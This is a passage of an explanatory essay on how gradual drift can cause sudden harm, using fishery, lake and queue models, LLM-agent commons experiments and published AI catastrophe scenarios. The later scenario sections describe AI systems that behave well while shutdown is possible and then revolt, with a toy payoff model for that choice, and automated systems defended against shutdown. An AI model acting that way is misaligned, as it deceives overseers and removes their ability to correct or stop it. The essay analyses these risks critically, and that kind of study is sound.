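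In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and did so more often when a task required more expertise. They may be rationing their attention sensibly, and they can also check answers outside the chat. But the messages would look much the same if they had begun to accept some answers unread, as the overloaded clerk does.

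Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that AI research agents raise for science funders and policymakers is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. In some fields, machines can do this. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, has greatly reduced the effort needed for validation. But validating a predicted protein function requires laboratory work.

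If capacity grows in proportion to the load, items pass through the queue faster. At 90% utilisation, the average time is 0.1 days with 90 arrivals a day and a capacity of 100, but 0.01 days with 900 arrivals and a capacity of 1,000. Overload therefore depends on whether checking can grow as fast as production, and a field with automatic checking can absorb an increase that would overwhelm a laboratory.

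### AI music on Deezer

AI-generated uploads to Deezer, a French music-streaming service, have increased greatly with little visible effect on what people hear. According to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026), daily uploads of fully AI-generated tracks rose from 10,000 to about 75,000 in just over a year. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that they had reached nearly 90,000 by July 2026 and made up more than half of all new music on peak days.

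Yet in April, when AI tracks made up 44% of uploads, The Star reported that they accounted for only 1–3% of streams. SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026) reports that 85% of streams on AI tracks in 2025 were fake. If the same proportion of the 1–3% is fake, real people listening to AI tracks account for less than 0.5% of all streams.

Since early 2025, Deezer has run software that detects AI-generated tracks, and it keeps the tracks it finds out of its recommendations. Suppose that the software misses a fraction *m* of them. If *u* tracks arrive each day, only *m × u* can still appear in recommendations, and the harm to listeners becomes

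*h = D(m × u)*

If the software missed 5%, 90,000 uploads would do as much harm as 4,500 unfiltered ones. With filtering, it would take twenty times as many uploads to do the same harm. If the damage function has a steep part, uploads could still reach it, but only at a much higher volume. The detector also runs automatically, so no human reviewer has to listen to 90,000 tracks a day.

The filter may not be the only reason for the low listening share. Most new tracks probably attract few listeners whoever makes them, and Deezer hasn't published a comparison with an unfiltered version of its service. The Star mentions AI-generated bands with millions of streams on Spotify, which suggests that AI music can find an audience, but a few successful bands aren't enough to estimate its share of listening there. Streams are also an incomplete measure of harm, because fake ones can divert money from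 musicians even if nobody hears the music.

Curl couldn't have copied this solution. Deezer's software only has to detect machine-made tracks, and Deezer can then demote them all without judging their quality. Curl's team needed to know whether a reported flaw was real, which takes an expert, and a filter that rejected every report written with AI would have rejected good ones too.

Deezer's protection also depends on *m* staying low. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the company has acknowledged that its software recognises only the output of certain music generators and that uploaders can get around it. Listeners would probably miss many of these tracks too. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) describes a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, in which 97% of people couldn't tell the difference. If a new generator raised the share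 of missed tracks from 5% to 50%, ten times as many would become eligible for recommendation, even if uploads did not grow. The official count of AI tracks would fall at the same time, because Deezer can count only the ones it detects.

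## When does the damage start to feed itself?

An overloaded clerk can still check 100 applications a day, however long the queue gets. But if boats catch too many fish, fewer remain to breed, and the stock produces fewer new fish the next year. The same catch then does more damage, and the decline can continue even if nobody fishes any harder.

Suppose a fisheries ministry judges itself by the weight of fish landed each year. Let *N* be the stock in thousands of tonnes. Without fishing, the stock grows each year by

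*rN(1 − N/K)*

Here *r* is the growth rate of a small stock with plenty of food, and *K* is the carrying capacity, the largest stock that the sea can sustain indefinitely. A small stock adds few fish because it has few parents, and a stock near *K* adds few because the fish compete for food. If boats take *H* a year, the stock changes at the rate

*dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H*

With *r* = 0.4 and *K* = 100, growth is highest at a stock of 50, where it is 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10, so a catch above 10 cannot be sustained.

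Setting growth equal to the catch and solving for *N* gives the stock sizes at which nothing changes:

*N = 50 ± 50 × √(1 − H/10)*

At a catch of 9.9, growth equals the catch when the stock is 55 or 45. A stock that starts at 100 settles at 55. If it slips to 54, growth is 9.94, slightly more than the catch, so it recovers. The balance at 45 is unstable, because at 44 growth is 9.86, slightly less than the catch, and the stock keeps shrinking. At a catch of 10.1 there is no balance, because boats take more than the fish can replace at every stock size.

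Raising the catch by 2%, from 9.9 to 10.1, therefore takes the long-run stock from 55 to zero. The limit of 10 is a tipping point. If the catch is held constant above that limit, the stock keeps falling, and once it is below 50, each loss makes the next one larger. At a catch of 10.1, the stock loses 0.1 a year when it stands at 50, 1.7 a year at 30 and 6.5 a year at 10.

### Crossing the limit slowly

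How long the collapse takes depends on how far the catch exceeds the limit. A stock of 100 vanishes after

*T = (10/e) × arctan(1/e), where e = √(H/10 − 1)*

with the angle in radians.

| Yearly catch | Years until the stock vanishes | Years taken to lose the last 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 147 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 26 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.2 |

At a catch of 10.1, the stock takes 111 years to fall from 60 to 40 units, because growth in that range almost replaces the catch. It then loses the last 40 units in 18 years. Landings stay at 10.1 throughout, so a ministry that watched only landings would see nothing wrong for 147 years, until the stock ran out.

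The fish stock acts as a buffer, like the farmers' aquifer. Rain refills an aquifer at the same rate however empty it is, but a fish stock refills more slowly as it shrinks, so the longer the ministry waits, the further it has to cut the catch. While the stock is at 50, cutting the catch from 10.1 to 9.9 is enough to save it. At 30, the ministry would have to cut the catch below 8.4, and at 10, below 3.6.

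People may therefore still have time to respond after a tipping point is crossed. In the first row, they have more than a century if someone monitors the fish population.

### Why a murky lake stays murky

Some systems don't recover when the pressure on them returns to a level they used to tolerate. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues set out the standard model of this in 2001. *Reconciling global tipping point theories* (Dearing, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) gives well-mixed shallow lakes as the typical case. In a clear lake, plants on the bed hold down the mud. Fertiliser from farms feeds algae, which cloud the water and block the plants' light. Once the plants die, waves stir up the mud and the nutrients in it, which keeps the water cloudy.

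A simple version of the model is

*dx/dt = a − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)*

where *x* is the murkiness of the water and *a* is the inflow of nutrients. The second term is what settles or washes away. The last term is what the lake bed releases, which is close to 0 while *x* is well below 1 and close to 1 when *x* is well above it. The numbers are invented, but they give the following long-run murkiness.

| Nutrient inflow | If the lake starts clear | If the lake starts murky |
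|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

As the inflow rises, the lake stays fairly clear until the inflow reaches 0.66, where murkiness jumps from 0.77 to 1.64. Cutting the inflow back to 0.6 barely helps, although the lake was clear at that level before. It clears only when the inflow drops below 0.39, 41% below the level that clouded it. This is hysteresis, where a system that has collapsed recovers only after the pressure falls well below the level that caused the collapse.

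Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern on land in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*. They report that observational studies support a shift from forest to savanna when rainfall falls to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but a shift back to forest only when it rises to about 2,000. Between those levels, the vegetation depends on what was growing there before. Rocha and colleagues add that a single "point" is a simplification, because real systems respond to several pressures at once and random variation blurs the boundary.

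### Northern cod

Northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and Labrador, once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) records that catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The spawning stock shrank until the late 1970s, recovered during the 1980s, fell rapidly in the early 1990s and reached its lowest point in 1995. The government imposed a moratorium in 1992, although limited inshore fishing continued in most years.

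Nobody can count the cod in the sea, so managers need a proxy for their abundance. A cheap one is catch per unit of effort, such as the tonnes that a trawler brings up per hour. It works well if half as many fish means half the catch per hour. The more general relationship is

*catch rate = q × N^β*

where *q* is a constant that depends on the boats and their gear. If β is 1, the catch rate is proportional to abundance. If β is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability.

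*Experimental demonstration of catch hyperstability from habitat aggregation, not effort sorting* (Ross, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) measured β in a recreational fishery by changing the number of fish and having anglers fish there under controlled conditions each week. The measured β was 0.47, so a stock that has lost half its fish still yields 72% of the original catch rate, and one that has lost 90% yields 34%. Ross and colleagues attribute the effect to fish gathering in the same habitat, where anglers can still find them. A trawl fishery for cod could have a different β, but the same mechanism can operate there.

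Research surveys found such gathering among northern cod. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that the share of survey tows with less than 100 kilograms of cod rose gradually from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992, while tows of 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22% to 2%. But tows of more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, when they disappeared. Surveys of the whole area showed cod thinning out for a decade, but fishing boats went to the dense patches that remained, and some fleets' catch rates rose while the population collapsed.

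In the harvest model, a misleading proxy of this kind can create a tipping point. Suppose the ministry lets boats take 20% of its estimate of the stock. If the estimate is right, the permitted catch falls whenever the stock does, and the stock settles at 50. At 22% it would settle at 45, so a small mistake in setting the share has a small effect. Only a share of 40% or more would wipe out the stock.

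Now suppose the ministry estimates the stock from catch rates with an exponent of 0.47, and that the estimate is correct when the stock is 100. When 50 units remain, the ministry believes there are 72 and permits a catch of 14.4 instead of 10. After 15 years only 20 units remain, but the estimate is 47. The stock vanishes after about 22 years. Under this rule, the stock collapses if the ministry permits a catch of more than about 15% of its estimate.

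#### Fishing or cold water?

Scientists disagree about what caused the real collapse. *Spatial and temporal variation* concludes that excessive fishing was the only significant cause. It attributes the catch rates to the stock keeping a small, constant number of dense groups, which drew in fish from the thinner areas around them. It also holds that the southward change in biomass did not come from cod moving south. In *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) found instead that cod did move south in the early 1990s, and that the shift was not just an impression created by boats fishing out one local population after another.

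Fisheries and Oceans Canada links the wider collapse of the region's marine life to overfishing and extreme cold. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. The 2026 assessment estimates that the rate of natural deaths among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. If fish died only of natural causes, about 67% would survive a year at a rate of 0.4, but only 8% at 2.5. The model behind these estimates divides deaths between fishing and everything else, so it would count any unreported catch it didn't correct for as natural deaths.

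Both explanations could be partly right. The estimated death rate from fishing exceeded the natural one for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, so cold water and a lack of food may only have triggered the collapse of a stock that fishing had already weakened. A single collapse isn't enough to establish this, because nobody knows what the same cold would have done to a lightly fished stock.

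Northern cod have also recovered more slowly than stocks do in the harvest model, where a stock grows from 1% to 50% of its carrying capacity in less than 12 years once fishing stops. Fishing has killed less than 5% of older northern cod a year since 2004, but the stock hardly grew between 2016 and 2024. This looks like hysteresis, but it could also mean that the sea now supports fewer cod because capelin have never returned to their earlier numbers. Strict hysteresis requires two possible states under the same conditions, as in the lake table, and conditions for cod have changed.

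The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. In its July 2026 assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% range of 423,000 to 696,000, and a 70% probability that the stock was in the "Healthy Zone". If boats continue to take the 42,867 tonnes authorised for 2025–26, the department estimates a 36% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than it is now.

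The "healthy" label is a proxy too. It depends on the size of the stock relative to reference points, which scientists calculate from the stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. Revisions have lowered the reference points, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the weight of fish alone would justify. The latest assessment's estimates rise from 284,000 tonnes in 2022 to 542,000 in 2026, so Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* seems to go too far when it denies that there has been a meaningful increase in cod. But the estimates have wide margins of error, and the assessors left out tagging data from 2020 onwards because the data conflicted with the surveys and reported catches.

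### Can AI agents share a lake?

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation built to test whether AI agents can manage a shared resource. In its fishing version, five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and can talk. If fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the stock collapses and the run ends. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

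If the lake starts full, the agents can take a total of 50 tonnes a month forever. If they take 51, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tonnes to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38, so in the sixth month the lake can't supply the catch. The decline speeds up because every missing fish would have produced another.

The best of the fifteen models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%, and most of the others never did. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer after three months to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had learned to cooperate, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

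Most of the failures happened too quickly to be slow drift, though, as the weaker models usually exhausted the resource in the first month or two. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, point out that agents make their first catch before they can talk to each other. In their replication, five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tonnes each in the first month and emptied the lake.

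Curvo and colleagues ran only the fishing version of the original game, usually three to five times per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again lasted 12 months, and so did DeepSeek-V3, with almost the largest possible catch. GPT-4o-mini also lasted 12 months once the researchers added one sentence to the instructions explaining that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. That amount was the sustainable limit, so the improvement may have come more from the number than from any moral principle.

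A gradual change in a group's membership can also cause sudden collapse. In runs that mixed models, four DeepSeek-V3 agents withstood one GPT-4o-mini agent's large first catch and then persuaded it to take less, and the lake survived every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived only one run in three. With three, it collapsed in the first month every time.

Two follow-ups from 2026 gave the agents ways to govern themselves. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let agents elect a leader each round and made regrowth random, so that the remaining fish stock could triple or not grow at all. Elected leadership raised survival time by 129%.

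In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish a round, or 35 between them. An agent that fell short and had no savings was out of the game for good. Rehm also lowered the lake's carrying capacity during some games. The last two columns of the table give the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving.

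| Carrying capacity | Sustainable catch | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The benefit of laws in the first row is uncertain. After correcting for the study's six comparisons, Rehm calculates a p-value of 0.21, so the difference could easily be chance. The effect of falling capacity is much larger. A catch of 35 is well within the limit when the lake can sustain a catch of 50, but it exceeds the sustainable catch by 2.5 once capacity falls to 65. The stock then drops from 65 to 60, 50 and 30, which is too few to feed everyone.

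Agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini followed this path closely. In games without laws, they took about 35 units a round, which was just what they needed. All five runs survived when the lake's capacity stayed at 100. When it fell to 65, the agents still took about 35, and all five runs collapsed in the eighth round. This is the closest these experiments came to slow drift causing sudden harm. It didn't require greed, because the agents only had to keep taking their usual amount after the capacity fell.

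In the harshest game, agents often proposed laws to remove members, which would have reduced the demand for fish, but they voted down nearly all of these laws. Starting the game with a shared reserve of 100 units raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did letting the models reason longer. The eight models included small and mid-sized ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not the strongest models of 2026, which might do better. A lake with five agents and exact rules is also much simpler than a real fishery, where nobody knows the sustainable catch and the fish can move.

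### Do real systems tip all at once?

Dearing and colleagues argue that the classic tipping model fits only simple, uniform systems. They call a system "hard" if it resists pressure and then changes abruptly as a whole, and "soft" if it changes in many small steps. They suggest that most ecosystems, and most systems in which people and nature interact, may be soft.

Their main evidence comes from magnets, because nobody can experiment on the Amazon by repeatedly pushing it past a tipping point. A magnet consists of one or more domains, regions in which all the magnetic units point the same way. When experimenters apply a growing magnetic field in the opposite direction, a magnet with a single domain stays as it is until it flips all at once. They need a strong field in the original direction to flip it back, so it shows strong hysteresis. In a magnet with many domains, each domain flips at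 a different field strength, so the magnet changes in steps and is easier to return to its earlier state.

Dearing and colleagues compare the domains to patches of vegetation. In dry regions, plants help their close neighbours by holding water in the soil but compete with plants farther away, which produces stripes and spots. In mathematical models, such landscapes respond to drought by rearranging their patches step by step, and they also recover in steps.

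The analogy with magnets can show that one kind of structure produces gradual change, but not how many ecosystems have that structure. The ecological reviews that Dearing and colleagues cite are better evidence on that question. One review of large databases found that thresholds were uncommon. Other studies found that algae in shallow lakes may rise in proportion to nutrients, and that recovery is often more direct than hysteresis would imply. These findings count against the classic model in the systems it should fit best. A particular lake could still tip, since a few lakes may not follow the overall pattern.

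The objection weakens any argument that a large, varied system must collapse all at once because a simple model of it does. It also weakens the hope that statistical warning signs will appear before a collapse. It does not affect the harvest model's main result where a stock mixes freely and boats take a fixed amount. Self-reinforcing decline also remains possible, because each patch can still tip abruptly and one patch's collapse can put pressure on the next. Banks can fail together in a similar way if a run on one frightens the depositors of another.

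Gradual change can also end abruptly. Erhai Lake in China deteriorated for several decades, then collapsed around the turn of the century. Dearing and colleagues suggest that a system becomes harder as it loses variety, until it behaves like a magnet with one domain. Northern cod may have followed a similar course, thinning out for a decade before the last dense groups disappeared.

How fast the pressure grows also matters. When experimenters increased the magnetic field faster, the magnet flipped sooner, though at a higher field, and was harder to flip back. If they reversed the field before every domain had flipped, the magnet was easier to restore. By analogy, people who act partway through a gradual decline may avoid most of the hysteresis, even after parts of the system have tipped.

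Dearing and colleagues also expect managed systems to be harder than wild ones, because management usually simplifies a system. If a farm replaces mixed vegetation with one high-yielding crop, a drought that would have killed only some of the wild plants may destroy the whole crop. The researchers haven't tested this hypothesis. If it is right, pursuing a proxy such as yield can both widen the gap and remove the variety that would have made the damage gradual.

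## Which AI catastrophe scenarios rely on slow drift causing sudden harm?

Several AI researchers fear that automation could make a whole society fragile or leave it running for purposes other than people's own. In their scenarios, AI systems gradually take over work and decisions until people are extinct or permanently without control, and no machine has to seize power overnight. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes two such outcomes. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines automated companies that use up what people need to live. In Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), many smaller AI harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to lose influence because economies and governments stop needing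 them.

All of these start with slow drift, but only some end in sudden harm.

| Scenario | Gap | Buffer or capacity | Damage function | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Part I | Distance between measured results and what people want; no unit given | People's capacity to repair proxies; size not stated | Gradual; shape not stated | None |
| Christiano, Part II | Dependence on automated systems; no unit given | Ability to recover from a mass failure; size not stated | Steep once recovery is impossible; threshold not stated | War, natural disaster or cyberattack |
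| Critch | Land, water and oxygen lost to machines | Remaining stocks; sizes not stated | Set by what the human body needs | None needed |
| Kasirzadeh | Accumulated AI disruptions; no common unit | Social resilience; no measure given | Collapse past a threshold; value not stated | Attack on power grids |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Loss of human influence; several measures proposed | Society's need for human work; amount not stated | Not stated; harm may be gradual | None |

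None of them gives the size of a buffer or the position of a threshold. More formal work has the same difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed scale. It also points out that a widening gap doesn't establish that a catastrophe will follow, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

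### Harm as slow as the drift

Christiano's first scenario depends on trial and error working for some tasks but not others. A campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that win a voter's support, but it can't use trial and error to help the voter decide whether the candidate would create the kind of society the voter wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it favours goals that people can measure over short periods. In the scenario, companies come to raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces lower the number of complaints by suppressing them.

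For a while, people can notice these problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. Christiano expects this to become too difficult for human reasoning as the system grows more complex. In other words, people can repair only so many proxies in a given time. If proxies break faster than that, the backlog would grow like the overloaded clerk's, faster and faster but without a jump. Christiano doesn't predict a jump either. He expects people to get richer for a while and experts to disagree about whether things are going well, and there may be no "discrete point" at which everyone recognises the failure.

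Kulveit and colleagues describe a similarly slow loss and explain its causes in more detail. States educate and protect their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the security forces, these reasons weaken, even if every system does what its owner asks. The paper compares governments in this position with oil states, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to answer to them.

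Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Even absolute disempowerment could arrive gradually and unevenly, with some goods becoming more expensive before others disappear.

The loss would be catastrophic because it would be permanent. In the model of the murky lake, people can clear the water by cutting the inflow of nutrients far enough. Here, people who wanted to reduce automation would no longer have the power to do so, because they would have no labour to withhold and there would be no soldiers who might refuse an order. Society could pass the point of no return in a year when nobody was worse off than before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed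 forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues leave the question of where such tipping points lie to future research.

Their paper does contain one example of steady drift causing sudden harm. In an illustrative graph inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh's simulations, the share of tasks that machines can't do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. This can happen if the tasks that still need humans limit how much can be produced. Employers pay more and more for those tasks until so few are left that too many workers compete for them. Until shortly before the collapse, someone watching wages would think automation was good for workers. The graph is a simplified model rather than a forecast, and the paper's main argument doesn't depend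 on it.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how a single user can lose control to an AI system that can only give advice. The system gains power as the user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how fast that happens. Suppose it gives ten answers a day, and its developer has checked that acting on any one of them lowers the user's welfare by at most one point. If the user follows 5% of the answers without checking, the loss is at most half a point a day. At 95%, it is up to 9.5 points, although no single answer has become more harmful. A safety limit on each answer therefore doesn't limit the total harm. But the harm in this example is proportional to the user's trust, so it is sudden only if trust grows suddenly.

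An August 2025 reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. A few people would then likely hold great power, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their owners don't share. Kulveit and colleagues' paper cites a counterexample, the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its initial wealth. The reply still makes a good case that some people would probably keep control. Its argument is less reassuring for everyone else, because it expects only a small fraction of people to own the capital.

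### Running out of what people need

Critch's scenario begins with software that helps managers run companies. Firms that use it outcompete firms that don't, and it soon replaces most managers. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with each other, until they can operate without any outside company. Critch calls this network the "production web". Within a few years, most of its human workers have retired on generous terms. Its goods are so cheap that regulators, who judge companies by their effect on consumers, struggle to make a case against it.

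Production is the proxy here. By the time people agree that the web is not serving their long-term interests, they depend on it for basic needs, and its facilities are too well defended for anyone to shut down. The machines then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

This is the clearest case of a resource steadily running down to a fixed threshold. The gap can be measured in physical units, such as hectares of farmland lost, and the human body's needs set the threshold. As with the farmers' aquifer, the stock running too low is enough to cause the harm, without any other failure on the last day.

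How suddenly people die depends on how they share the remaining food. Suppose the world has 100 units of farmland, feeding everyone takes 50, and machines take one unit a year. Nobody goes hungry for the first 50 years. If the rich then keep buying full diets while the poor go without, hunger spreads to another 2% of the population each year and takes 50 more years to reach everyone. If people instead share the food equally, and nobody can live on less than 80% of a normal diet, everyone survives until year 60, then starts to starve at the same time.

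A fixed threshold for each person produces sudden harm to humanity only if people reach it at about the same time. Oxygen comes closest to meeting this condition, because everyone breathes from the same atmosphere. Critch doesn't specify which resource would run out first or how people would divide it.

He tells the story in several versions to show that the order of events matters little as long as competition rewards faster production. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and keep pace with the new companies. A reviewer commenting on the post is unconvinced that companies would be as efficient as the story assumes, since large companies can survive for a long time without being efficient and customers may rebel. If the reviewer is right, the gap would grow more slowly, but machines that took half a unit of farmland a year would still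 reach the same threshold in twice the time, unless someone stopped them.

The fastest version does not rely on slow drift. Automated organisations come to dominate the economy in about a year, then start building factories that each produce five more factories a day. Counting in whole days, one factory becomes about 60 million in ten days if the materials last. A stock of materials ten times as large would last little more than one extra day. Harm in this version would be sudden even if it were proportional to the gap between the metric and human welfare, because the gap itself would grow so quickly.

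### A weakened society meets a shock

In Christiano's second scenario, a long quiet period ends in sudden disaster. Developers train AI systems by searching through many possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake. These would score well too, since behaving well is a way to gain influence while people can still switch a system off. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together.

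Two separate things then make the harm sudden. One is that the AI systems change their behaviour. Let *R* be the chance that society would recover from a revolt and shut down the systems involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 20 units of influence if it keeps behaving well, 100 if it joins a revolt that succeeds and none if it joins one that fails. Revolt pays when

*100 × (1 − R) > 20*

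which means when *R* is below 80%. If *R* starts at 100% and falls by one percentage point a year, the system behaves well for twenty years and then stops. A war that temporarily lowered *R* by ten points would bring the change forward to year 10. For a similar reason, Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a conflict, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, since that would be the first moment when recovery was impossible.

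Systems with more to lose from a failed revolt would wait longer, so in a society with many different systems, scattered revolts might come before a general one. But each revolt could lower *R* for the remaining systems and trigger the next.

The other cause is the lost ability to recover, which would be dangerous even if no AI system sought influence. Suppose each automated system that fails makes an average of *k* others fail. As long as *k* is below 1, one failure leads on average to a total of

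*1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)*

failures. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If companies connect their systems more closely, so that *k* rises from 0.5 by 0.01 a year, the average cascade grows from 2 systems to 10 over forty years and from 10 to 100 over the next nine. This is the same pattern as the delays in the licensing office. Once *k* exceeds 1, a single failure can spread through the entire network.

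The two causes call for different remedies. Better training might prevent AI systems from seeking influence, but it would not stop honest systems from failing together in conditions they were never trained for. Keeping people able to run hospitals and power stations by hand would help with both problems, because it would raise *R* and lower *k*. Christiano warns that reducing dependence on machines could be very expensive.

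He also describes a version without an obvious disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. In that case, control could have been lost gradually over many years, and only the discovery would be sudden.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario relies on lost resilience alone. Many AI systems each damage particular parts of society, and the damage adds up and interacts until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the hypothesis of a decisive catastrophe, in which a single superintelligent system causes the disruption, reaches almost every part of society and meets no effective resistance.

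Her example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack infrastructure, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust hampers attempts to restore order. AI failures spread to health care and communications, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

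Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the example of simultaneous blackouts on three continents illustrates this poorly, because they would be a disaster for a healthy society too. Silicon Valley Bank is a better illustration, since a fairly small loss set off the run. A more convincing scenario would start with a shock that societies have survived before, such as a blackout in one region, and explain why it would now spread.

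Kasirzadeh explicitly sets aside the value of the critical thresholds and the mathematics of sudden transitions, and lists the interaction of feedback loops as an open modelling problem. The scenario would be easier to test if resilience were measured separately, for example by the number of days hospitals can run without the grid. If people infer resilience only from whether society collapsed, no outcome could count against the hypothesis.

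Other researchers sometimes merge her scenario with gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as disruptions that accumulate until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But in its example, based on an account of an AI-dominated economy, AI displaces workers, who then can't afford to live, without any separate shock.

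A sudden collapse might also be temporary. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 demonstrated. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that societies can't recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a 2020 argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people live in many different places and circumstances, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere.

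### Very large reserves

Critch's scenario requires machines to exhaust a resource people need, and some of these resources are enormous. EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, a post about the environment rather than AI, says the atmosphere holds enough oxygen to last hundreds of thousands of years even if production stopped.

That is a strong objection if people and machines use oxygen at a steady rate, but a weaker one if use keeps growing. A reserve that would last *N* years at today's rate lasts only

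*T = ln(1 + gN) / g*

years if use grows at a rate *g*. With *N* = 300,000 and growth of 3% a year, it lasts about 300 years. By then, yearly use would be about 9,000 times today's. The machines would also need enough fuel or metal to react with all that oxygen, so something else might stop the growth first.

Critch has since given dates that oxygen depletion could meet only if consumption grew much faster. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which he put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. To use up a 300,000-year oxygen reserve in ten years, consumption would have to more than triple every year. But his forecast doesn't depend on oxygen, because he also names pollution and armed conflict as possible causes.

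The best reply to the objection is that people need all of these resources, so a huge reserve of one doesn't help if another runs out. Losing farmland does harm with almost no delay, because once a factory covers a field, the next harvest is lost. EcoResilience Initiative's figure that half the soil should last 1,000 years or more accounts for soil loss, but not for machines taking the land. The scenario is thus most plausible for farmland, though unequal access would probably spread those deaths over many years. It is least plausible for oxygen, where the deaths would be most sudden.

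### Prices and substitutes

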